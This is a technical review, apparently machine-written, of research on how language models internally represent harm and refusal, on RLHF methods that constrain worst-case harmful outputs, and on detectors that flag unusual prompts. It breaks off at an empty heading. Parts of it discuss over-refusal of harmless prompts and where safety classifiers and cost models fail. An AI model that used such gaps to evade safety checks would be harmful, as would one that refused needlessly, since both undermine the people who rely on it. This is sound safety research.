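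Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) offer a better comparison in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, because all seven of their categories were harms. For each category, they selected the 20 features that mattered most for refusal. Seven of the 20 were common to all the categories in Gemma 2 2B, and ten were in Llama 3.1 8B. Their experiments suggested that the shared features lead directly to refusal, while the others probably represent the kind of harm, such as violence or drugs, and activate the shared ones. If so, a model recognizes different harms separately and then refuses them all in much the same way.

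### Refusal has more than one dimension

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions without comparing groups of prompts. They started from random vectors and adjusted them step by step until the vectors controlled refusal. Adding more of a vector, for example, made a refusal more likely. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions.

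A cone in this sense contains every combination of a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. With two basis vectors at right angles, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. In principle, every direction in the cone controls refusal, but the weakest directions controlled it less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because a language model's later layers combine activations in nonlinear ways. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction from the activations also weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, "representational independence", which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that came close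 to meeting this condition and still affected refusal.

These results count against the idea that refusal is one-dimensional, but they don't show that harms fall into separate types. A cone is continuous, with no gaps between directions. Wollschläger and colleagues did not sort the prompts by type of harm, and they note that they trained all the directions on the same target responses. Independence doesn't imply separate groups either, since points spread evenly over a square vary independently from left to right and from top to bottom but form one group.

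Some of the extra dimensions may concern how a model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. They fitted a direction for each group that separates it from neutral questions, and the two directions were about 75° apart in Gemma 2 9B. The angle means little by itself because they used only ten prompts per group in a space with 3,584 coordinates, where a flat boundary can separate 20 points perfectly even with random labels.

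Khindkar and Povarova's steering experiment is more informative. They added the difference between the mean activations for harmful and neutral prompts to the activations for questions about the model. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed. Terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.16. Part of the rise may come from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the count also included. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

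### Harmless words and dangerous results

A command to a robot can be dangerous without sounding harmful. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 600 household robot commands, of which 300 were safe, 113 were openly harmful (such as "ignite the curtain"), and 187 sounded harmless but had dangerous physical results (such as "microwave an egg"). The researchers trained one probe to distinguish the openly harmful commands from the safe ones, and another to distinguish the harmless-sounding dangerous commands from the safe ones. The angle between the two probes' directions was 72° to 76° in four sizes of Qwen2.5.

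Most of that angle appears even when the commands are grouped at random. Wang and colleagues split the 300 unsafe commands randomly into groups of 113 and 187, trained a probe on each group, and repeated this 200 times. The average angle was 60°, because probes trained on a few hundred examples with thousands of coordinates differ a lot by chance. No random split reached the observed 76°, so the difference between the types is real, but it adds only about 16°. They ran this control only on the smallest of the four models.

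Even the extra 16° could partly reflect vocabulary. Wang and colleagues used 25 keywords to separate the two types of unsafe command, and a classifier based only on which words appeared could tell safe commands from unsafe ones with 79.8% accuracy. They therefore built a second dataset in which the danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, and neither is enough to identify it alone. The word-based classifier did no better than guessing on this dataset, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.72 on combinations it had not been trained on. Models evidently represent some physical danger that single words don't reveal, although the researchers did not compare it with openly harmful text in this second test.

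The probe trained on openly harmful commands caught only 20% to 33% of the harmful commands that sounded harmless. A single linear probe trained on both types caught 79% to 82% of the harmless-sounding ones and at least 94% of the openly harmful ones, but it also wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of safe commands. The two types differed enough that a probe trained on one could miss most of the other, but a single linear probe could still detect much of both.

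### Behaviors within a line of reasoning

Harm can also vary in kind within a single response. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, collected 1,018 examples of models reasoning their way toward harmful answers, containing 56,931 sentences. Each sentence is labeled with one of 16 behaviors, such as noting a risk, inventing an innocent motive for the user, giving harmful details, or explaining how to avoid detection. The researchers computed a direction for each behavior and compared four pairs. Throughout the model, the directions for giving harmful details and for explaining how to avoid detection were at right angles, and those for noting a risk and for overriding the tendency to refuse were very nearly so.

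These angles are less informative than they seem, because each direction contrasts one behavior with all the others. Anything the 16 behaviors have in common cancels out, including the harmful subject of the conversation. Suppose 16 equally common behaviors share a component of 10 units, and each also has its own component of 1 unit at right angles to everything else. The cosine between any two of them is 0.99 when they are measured from ordinary text at zero, but -0.07 when each is measured from the average of the other 15. We would therefore expect this method to give directions nearly at right angles even if the behaviors were nearly identical in most respects.

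Probes indicate more directly how separate the behaviors are. When Kakkar and colleagues merged the labels into harmful and safe, linear probes had an average F1 above 0.85. With all 16 labels, the average fell to between 0.46 and 0.50. The correct label was among a probe's top five predictions about 97% of the time, so the activations do contain information about the specific behavior. But the behaviors overlap far more than 16 well-separated clusters would, unless many of the labels are wrong, which is possible because a language model assigned nearly all of them.

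### Different directions without separate modes

Suppose the average safe text is at (0, 0) and harmful texts are spread evenly along a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Someone labels the half nearer (10, 0) "fraud" and the other half "threats". The average fraud text is at (7.5, 2.5) and the average threat is at (2.5, 7.5), so the directions from the safe average to each have a cosine of 0.6. If the labeler keeps only the clearest examples, the tenth of the line at each end, the cosine falls to 0.1, an angle of 84°. Two harm directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular even when the harms form a continuum, if the examples leave out its middle.

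Separate modes can also lie in the same direction from the safe average, as two tight clusters at (5, 0) and (15, 0) do.

Clustering alone doesn't show whether harms form separate types. The most common method, k-means, starts with k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns k groups whatever the data look like. With k set to 2, it would cut the line of evenly spread points in half, and the two halves would account for 75% of the variance.

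Researchers often choose the number of clusters with a silhouette score, as Joad and colleagues did. The score compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The two halves of the even line would score 0.63 out of a maximum of 1, which looks fairly high. The score requires at least two clusters, so it can't show that the data form a single cluster.

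### Tests for modes

A better test is to fit mixture models with one component, two components and so on to some of the prompts, then calculate how probable each model makes the remaining prompts. Extra components almost always improve the fit to the first set, but they improve the fit to the held-out set only if they capture a real pattern in the data.

Several Gaussians can fit data better than one even when the data has no second mode. Several in a row fit points spread evenly along a line better than one does, and the combined heights of men and women have two components but one peak. Testing for a better fit also takes a lot of data. In Gemma 2 9B, the covariance of a single unrestricted Gaussian has about 6.4 million separate values, so a researcher with a few dozen prompts would first have to reduce the activations to a handful of coordinates.

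The dip test checks directly for separate peaks. It uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of cases at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve with that shape. A researcher compares this dip with those that occur by chance in samples of the same size from a flat distribution.

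The dip test works on one number per case, so the researcher must first choose a direction along which to measure the activations. The researcher must use different prompts to choose it, because a direction fitted to separate two small groups will show a gap between them even if the labels are random. The test is also poor at finding rare types. A group that makes up 1% of cases can change the cumulative curve by at most 0.01, however far it is from the rest. With 1,000 prompts, that is smaller than the dip of about 0.015 that a flat distribution exceeds one time in twenty.

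A third check is to repeat the clustering with different random starting points and different samples of prompts. If the groups change each time, they are arbitrary. For example, k-means might cut a round cluster in half at a different angle on each run. Stable groups are less conclusive, because k-means would divide points spread evenly along a line at the same place every time, even though they form no separate groups.

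A convincing case for modes would combine these tests and use prompts that people actually send, because lists of clear examples for each category leave out prompts that fall between categories.

None of the analyses above included a dip test or compared different numbers of components on held-out data. The table shows the source of each analysis's groups and the check that came closest to either of these tests.

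| Study | Source of the groups | Closest check |
|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Dataset labels | New samples of prompts; silhouette score for the 11 directions |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | No groups by type of harm | Independence of directions |
| Wang and colleagues | Keywords | Random splits of the unsafe commands |
| Kakkar and colleagues | 16 labels defined by the researchers | Classification of held-out sentences |
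| Khindkar and Povarova | Lists of prompts for each category | Classification of held-out prompts |
| Yeo and colleagues | Dataset labels | Overlap between sets of features |

Joad and colleagues tested whether average directions were stable, but not whether clusters of prompts were. The average of 32 prompts can be stable whether the prompts form one cluster or five. They also clustered only 11 points, one per category, so their clustering could not show whether the prompts form separate peaks within or between categories.

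### The same trade-off from every direction

Joad and colleagues also report a result that favors a single summary. When they steered each model toward refusal along each of the 11 directions, the trade-off was much the same: the model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

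| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98 / 65 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At strength 100 the model refuses almost everything, so the directions have little room to differ and their close match is not very informative. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results are easier to tell apart at moderate strengths. Even there, the directions differ mainly in the strength needed to produce a similar effect. For example, the direction for hate speech at strength 30 and the direction for treating the model as a person at strength 60 give almost the same pair of percentages.

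The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction, but mostly between harm and other reasons for refusing. In Gemma, steering along any of the six directions for harm or policy produced mainly refusals that cited safety or ethics, while steering along the direction for treating the model as a person produced only refusals that cited the model's limits.

Steering shows how a direction affects the output, but not how the model recognizes a harmful request. A model could detect different harms separately and still refuse them through the same mechanism, so steering that mechanism wouldn't show whether detection is separate or shared. The results of Yeo and colleagues suggest that separate features for violence or drugs activate shared features for refusal.

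Someone who favors a single summary can therefore conclude that one direction is often enough to make a model refuse more, and that several common harms are close together in its activations. That doesn't mean a detector built from one type of harm will catch the others, and the probe trained on openly harmful commands failed badly at this.

Someone who favors separate types may conclude that models represent differences between harms, and that a detector's training data should cover each type. The evidence doesn't yet show that the types are separate modes, or that each needs its own model. Wang and colleagues detected most commands of both types with one linear probe.

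## The case for constraining the worst outcomes instead of the average

A developer can try to prevent rare failures without deciding how many types of harm there are. If a cost model scores every response, the developer can limit the scores of the worst ones. Methods that protect particular groups, such as group-robust training, need someone to list the groups first. Limiting the worst scores doesn't require a list, but it works only if the cost model gives rare failures high scores and they appear often enough in training to be corrected.

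### A limit on the average

Most of this research builds on Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. Training pushes the cost model's scores above zero for responses labeled unsafe and below zero for those labeled safe, so zero marks the boundary between them.

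The chatbot's own training then maximizes

average reward - λ × (average cost - limit)

During training, the weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and falls once the average is below it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the changing weight did.

A limit on the average cost was easier to train for than the original limit on every response, because the average cost has the same form as the average reward, so one algorithm can handle both.

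The compromise worked well by ordinary standards. Over three rounds of training, the share of test responses that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The limit alone doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model fail and added them to the training data before the second and third rounds.

The weakness is that λ can fall while the model still produces harmful responses. The mixed model described earlier has 990 responses at -1 and ten at +8, so its average is -0.91, below a limit of zero. λ therefore falls, which weakens the pressure to correct the ten harmful responses.

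### Penalizing only positive costs

Peng and colleagues prevent safety compensation by replacing each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. In their two-response example, costs of -10 and +5 become 0 and +5, and the average rises from -2.5 to +2.5. The mixed model gets an average of 0.08, while a model whose responses all cost -0.91 gets 0. No term can be negative, so the average is zero only if every response is safe. Requiring an average of zero is therefore the same as imposing the limit on every response that Dai and colleagues had given up.

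The training method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), divides each batch of responses into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for a combination of helpfulness and harm, with weights of 1 / (1 + λ) and λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 15, the maximum in one of the experiments, harm gets 94% of the weight. Each step increases λ in proportion to the average of max(cost, 0), so λ never falls, unlike the weight in Safe RLHF.

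Peng and colleagues applied RePO to two small models and compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The cost model judged responses to prompts from the dataset used in training, while GPT-4o judged responses to other sets of prompts, so the two columns in the table aren't directly comparable.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness score |
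|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | -12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | -0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | -8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | -0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | -13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | -6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | -1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
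| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | -12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF clearly shows safety compensation. Its average cost is far below zero, yet more than 9% of its responses are unsafe. RePO cut that share by more than half and also improved helpfulness, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model already released by Dai and colleagues, and for Llama they trained the RePO model with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. Their earlier test, which started from a model that already met the average limit, was more controlled. Over five repetitions, Safe RLHF left about a third of each batch unsafe, while RePO left only a few responses unsafe.

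RePO removes cancellation but only part of the dilution. If training brought the average to exactly zero, no harmful response would remain, but it stopped short of that in both experiments. While the average is above zero, a rare group has little influence. With the Alpaca settings, the ten harmful responses in the mixed model would raise λ by only 0.008 per step, so λ would take 1,750 steps to climb from 1 to 15.

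The penalty depends on whether a method averages costs before or after applying the limit. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also penalize only costs above a limit, but they average first. With a limit of zero, the mixed model's penalty would be max(-0.91, 0), which is 0. They chose this order, arguing that a limit on each response would make training brittle because it would depend on the worst possible response. RePO seems to avoid that problem by averaging the positive costs instead of searching for the largest one.

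The costs that Pandit and colleagues use also run from 0 to 1, which limits how much low-cost responses can offset high-cost ones. If the average cost can be at most 0.05, it takes 19 responses at 0 to offset one at 1, so at most 5% of responses can score 1.

### More confidence in the average

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that developers can only estimate the average cost from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) sets aside some prompts for a final safety test. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost. The algorithm returns the model if this bound is below the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". If the developer chooses 90% confidence, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

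This is still a guarantee about the average. For a sample of 1,000 responses with the mixed model's costs, the 90% upper confidence bound is about -0.87, so the model passes. A larger sample would bring the bound closer to -0.91 and make the developer more confident in a model that gives a harmful response 1% of the time.

The training stage does slightly more to control the tail. It limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which a few extreme responses can raise. The standard deviation is about 0.90 for the mixed model and 0 for the uniform model. With batches of 128 and a safety test of 4,000 prompts, the multiple would be about 0.5, which gives the mixed model a total of -0.46. The standard deviation also doesn't distinguish harmful extremes from safe ones. It would be the same if the ten unusual responses had costs of -10 instead of +8.

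In 30 trials with a small model, Chittepu and colleagues' method never returned a model whose average cost was too high. With a larger model, they trained once at each of five cost limits from 0 to -12. Their method met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They also had GPT-4 compare the harmlessness of the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. Their method won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25.

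The guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common. If the harmful share of the mixed model's responses rose from 1% to 12%, its average cost would be +0.08, which exceeds the limit.

### Measuring the tail

The quantile is the simplest of several measures that statisticians and financial analysts use to describe the bad end of a distribution. A share q of responses have a cost at or below Q(q), so Q(0.5) is the median. In the mixed model, Q(q) is -1 for every q up to 0.99 and +8 above that, so a limit on the 95% quantile would miss the ten harmful responses.

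Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost of the worst share α of responses. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the formula as

CVaR = (1 / α) × the integral of Q(q) from q = 1 - α to 1

If α is 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest cost. A developer can require CVaR to be below some limit, as Safe RLHF does with the mean. The table shows CVaR for the mixed model and for a model in which only one response in a thousand has a cost of +8. If the limit is zero, a model with a positive CVaR fails.

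| Share of responses averaged | Ten in 1,000 harmful | One in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All | -0.91 | -0.99 |
| Worst 10% | -0.10 | -0.91 |
| Worst 5% | +0.80 | -0.82 |
| Worst 1% | +8.00 | -0.10 |
| Worst 0.5% | +8.00 | +0.80 |

The worst 10% of the mixed model's responses include 90 safe ones, enough to offset the ten harmful ones, but the worst 5% include only 40 safe ones, which is too few. CVaR lets safe responses within the tail offset harmful ones, so the tail level must suit the size of the harmful group. With these costs, a harmful group pushes the model over the limit only if the averaged share is less than nine times the group's own share. To catch failures that occur once in a million responses, a developer would have to average over less than the worst 0.0009% of responses.

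A spectral risk measure is more flexible. It is a weighted average of all the quantiles, with weights that add up to 1 and never decrease toward the harmful end. Equal weights give the mean. CVaR for the worst 10% gives no weight to the first 90% of quantiles and gives the rest ten times the weight they have in the mean. Weights can also increase gradually, for example in proportion to the quantile level q. Gradual weights may emphasize the tail less than they seem to. Weights proportional to q give the worst 1% of responses only 2% of the total weight, and the mixed model passes easily with a score of -0.82.

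First-order stochastic dominance compares two whole distributions without requiring a choice of weights. One model's harm is stochastically smaller than another's if it is no higher at any quantile and lower at some. This means the first model is no more likely than the second to exceed any given level of harm, so if we draw the risk curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, the first model's curve is never above the second's. When this condition holds, the first model does at least as well on every spectral risk measure, including the mean and CVaR at every level.

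Often neither of two models dominates the other. For example, the mixed model is less harmful than the uniform model at 99% of quantiles but much more harmful at the rest.

### Training on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a training method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares the model in training with a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It estimates the quantiles of both models' costs from samples and calculates how far the trained model's cost is below the reference model's at each quantile. It then requires the weighted sum of these differences to reach a target. The weights can be chosen to match any spectral risk measure.

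During training, a response earns a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed, so lower-cost responses earn more bonuses. The size of each bonus depends on how much lowering that quantile would help meet the target. Chittepu and colleagues calculate the bonuses with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. They smooth the calculation so that small changes in the model produce small changes in the bonuses.

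RAD does not strictly enforce dominance, because the sum counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model has 990 responses with a cost of -12 and ten with a cost of 50. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.99 × 12, or 11.88. That meets the target of 10 used in the experiments, even though the cost of the worst ten responses has risen from 0 to 50. With CVaR weights for the worst 10%, the improvements add up to 10.8, which also meets the target, but the average cost of the worst 10% has fallen by only 5.8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee holds only if the new model is no worse at any quantile, and report that this is typically close to true by the end of training.

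They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and compared them with Safe RLHF. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmfulness, then used the cost model to evaluate responses to BeaverTails test prompts. To test the versions on unfamiliar prompts, they used HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and had GPT-4o-mini pick the less harmful of two responses. The table shows results for five of the seven versions, averaged over three training runs. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

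| Method | Weight on the worst 1% | Safe on BeaverTails | Beat Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Lost to Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1.0% | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 1.0% | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, linear weights | 2.0% | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 3.0% | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 3.1% | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR for the worst 10% | 10.0% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

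The BeaverTails results support emphasizing the tail in training, since the share of safe responses rises with the weight on the worst 1%. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the gains come from the weighting and not from RAD's other differences, such as its reinforcement learning algorithm. The CVaR version had a somewhat higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as designed, a lower cost in the worst 10%. It was less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the power and exponential versions were about as helpful.

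The HarmBench results give weaker support. The power and exponential versions won clearly more often than they lost, but the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the typical variation between training runs. A sixth version, which targeted only the 90% quantile, was the least safe on BeaverTails, at 88%, and its results varied widely between runs.

Neither test contains a known rare group, so these results can't show whether RAD eliminates failures that occur once in a thousand responses. The calculations above suggest that its tail level, the worst 10%, is too broad for that. With a limit of zero, it would miss even the ten harmful responses in the mixed model.

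### Choosing the tail after training

No single tail level suits every use. A developer of a medical chatbot may care about the worst 1% of responses, but the same setting could make a creative writing assistant needlessly cautious. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reports that one model trained to work at many levels closely matched models trained separately for each level. The tests covered models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

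Their method relies on another formula for CVaR. In terms of costs, it is the lowest value that one can obtain, by varying a threshold η, from

η + (1 / α) × the average of max(cost - η, 0)

For the mixed model and the worst 5%, the best threshold η is -1. The average of max(cost + 1, 0) is 0.09, and -1 + 20 × 0.09 is 0.8, as before. RePO's penalty is the same average with the threshold fixed at zero. Liu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the best threshold for each prompt and tail level. A second small network adjusts some of the language model's parameters for the level the user selects. This controlled the model's behavior more reliably than stating the level in the prompt.

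But the method can miss rare failures concentrated in a few prompts, because it calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If all 1,000 prompts fail 1% of the time, the worst 5% of responses to every prompt average +0.8, so the measure detects the problem. If ten prompts always fail and the other 990 never do, CVaR is +8 for the ten and -1 for the rest at every tail level. The average over prompts is then -0.91, the same as the ordinary mean, so a failure confined to an unusual kind of prompt is just as easy to miss. RAD avoids this problem by combining the costs from all prompts before calculating quantiles.

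The mean also remains popular because it is easy to work with. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, returned to a limit on the average cost four months after RAD. Their method leaves the language model unchanged, generates several responses and chooses the one with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. With a limit on the average, a developer can find the right λ by searching over a single number, because raising λ never raises the average cost. Changing the limit only requires repeating that search on a small set of prompts.

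### Harm that the cost model misses

Every measure in this section depends on the cost model's scores. If the cost model gave the ten harmful responses a cost of -1, CVaR would be -1 at every tail level and RePO's penalty would be zero. This error would be most likely for a type of harm unlike anything in the training data.

Cost models make many mistakes even on familiar data. Dai and colleagues trained one on data from all three rounds. It correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe, but agreed with human judges about which of two responses was more harmful only 70% of the time. Peng and colleagues did not use their cost model to judge responses to the other prompt sets because they thought it might be inaccurate there.

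Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model relies too heavily on keywords. It classified a response as unsafe for saying that social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets) is "dangerous and unethical" and telling the user not to attempt it. It also gives safe scores to harmful responses that avoid the usual words. The researchers attribute some of the errors to the use of comparisons. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. If all five responses are safe, the comparisons push up the cost score of the least safe one, possibly above zero, which would mark it as unsafe.

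False alarms distort a tail measure more than an average. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives +9 to 20 of the 990 safe responses in the mixed model. The worst 1% of responses then consists entirely of false alarms, and training starts by making the model avoid harmless answers. Training still reaches the ten harmful responses, but only after the model has learned to avoid most of those harmless answers and become needlessly cautious.

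One remedy is to train a better cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs only on labels of safe or unsafe, using examples that included jailbreaks, role-playing and indirect requests. It agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time, and human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot to its competitors in about 60% of comparisons. Another remedy is to keep looking for failures and add them to the data, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. Both remedies depend on someone recognizing the new type of harm, so they lose some of the original advantage of not having to know the failure types.

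### Harm that training rarely samples

Reinforcement learning also can't penalize a harmful response until the model produces it. In a batch of 128 responses, the size Peng and colleagues used, a failure that occurs once in 100 responses has a 72% chance of appearing. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000, the chance is 12%, and a failure that occurs once in a million would appear in about one batch in 7,800. The other batches provide no direct information about that rarest failure, whatever tail measure the developer uses. Training may still make it less likely indirectly, by correcting similar responses or making other responses more likely.

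A stricter tail level also makes the estimates noisier because they use fewer responses. In a batch of 128, the worst 10% is about 13 responses, but the worst 1% is only about one.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that success makes this problem worse. As a model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training corrects them less and less often. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce bad responses that the first might plausibly give, and then trains the first to make those responses less likely. The second model aims for a distribution in which each response has a probability proportional to

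(its probability under the first model) × e^(-β × reward)

Suppose β is 1 and a bad response has a probability of one in a thousand and a reward 7 points lower than every other response. Its probability in the new distribution is about 52%, because e^7 is roughly 1,100. A small batch would then almost certainly include it.

Because there may be several kinds of bad response, Zhao and colleagues trained the second model with an error measure that heavily penalizes it for missing any part of the target distribution. The more common measure would let the model concentrate on one or two kinds of failure and neglect the rest.

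Zhao and colleagues illustrated the effect with DistilGPT2, a very small model, completing the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The task is so short that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word instead of estimating it from samples. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. In further experiments, RePULSe achieved a better balance between average reward and the probability of bad responses, and resisted adversarial prompts better. Each RePULSe training step took about twice as much computation, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair.

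This is good evidence that training can address rare failures even when ordinary batches don't include them. But the second model has to find those failures first, and the reward model's scores guide its search. If the reward model scores an unusual harmful response as acceptable, the formula doesn't push the second model to produce it more often.

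## The case for modelling safe behavior and flagging everything else

Reward models, safety classifiers and limits on the worst outcomes all depend on someone recognizing a harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives attackers a lasting advantage. An attacker needs only one kind of prompt missing from the training data, while developers have to keep extending their list of harms. Ganguly and colleagues propose learning what safe prompts look like and flagging whatever differs from them, so that nobody has to know how many types of harm there are.

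The geometry of activations gives some support to this idea. When two equally common harmful types lie on opposite sides of the safe texts, the difference of means is zero, but a detector that measures distance from the safe texts catches both. It also catches a new harmful type that lies in another direction.

### Measuring how unusual a text is

Density estimation means fitting a distribution to examples. A developer first turns each safe text into a vector, either by taking a language model's activations or by computing an embedding with a text encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. The developer then fits a distribution to these vectors and flags any new text whose vector falls where the density is low.

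If the distribution is a single Gaussian, low density means a large Mahalanobis distance d from the mean μ:

d² = (x - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x - μ)

Here x is the new text's vector and Σ is the covariance of the safe vectors. When the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each one by its standard deviation and then takes the ordinary distance. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. A text 10 units from the mean has an unremarkable distance of 1 if it differs only on the first coordinate, but a distance of 10 if it differs only on the second.

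Safe uses may form several clusters, such as recipes and computer code, and a mixture of Gaussians can give each cluster its own center. Nearest-neighbor methods assume no shape and flag a text if, for example, its fifth-closest safe text is far away. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the safe examples, and the developer chooses roughly what share to leave outside.

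### Likely but not typical

Low density is an unreliable sign of strangeness when vectors have many coordinates. Suppose vectors follow a Gaussian with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is usually close to 32, the square root of 1,024. About 90% of points lie between 30.8 and 33.2 from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but there is so little space near it that practically all the points lie in a thin shell far from it.

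Information theorists call such a region the typical set. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a real run will have about 600 heads because so many sequences do. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would miss a run of 1,000 heads, while a typicality test would flag it because it is far more probable than a typical sequence.

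Density models do make this kind of mistake. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) cites several studies in which generative models rated unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones.

Ganguly and colleagues report that 10,000 safe embeddings, each with 1,024 coordinates, form a shell, as the theory predicts. Their detector, T3, uses each prompt's neighbors rather than its distance from the center of that shell.

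### How T3 works

Ganguly and colleagues collected a safe set of about 40,000 prompts from public sets of instructions for chatbots, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. They describe the safe set as free of harmful text, but they also list HH-RLHF as a source and acknowledge that its "safe" examples contain a lot of profanity.

T3 embeds each prompt with three text encoders and scales every embedding to length 1. For each encoder, it then computes four features of a new prompt using two kinds of ball. The first kind is centered on a safe prompt and is just large enough to hold that prompt's k nearest safe neighbors; every safe prompt has one. The second is centered on the new prompt and is just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbors from the batch of prompts under test.

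| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the new prompt is inside any safe prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of safe prompts' balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of safe prompts |
| Recall | Share of safe prompts inside the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any safe prompt is inside the new prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |

Each prompt now has 12 numbers. Ganguly and colleagues split the safe prompts into two halves for the neighbor calculations, so that no prompt counts as its own neighbor. They then fitted either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the safe prompts' numbers to learn which values are normal. The less a new prompt's numbers resemble those of safe prompts, the higher its score.

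### Strong and weak results

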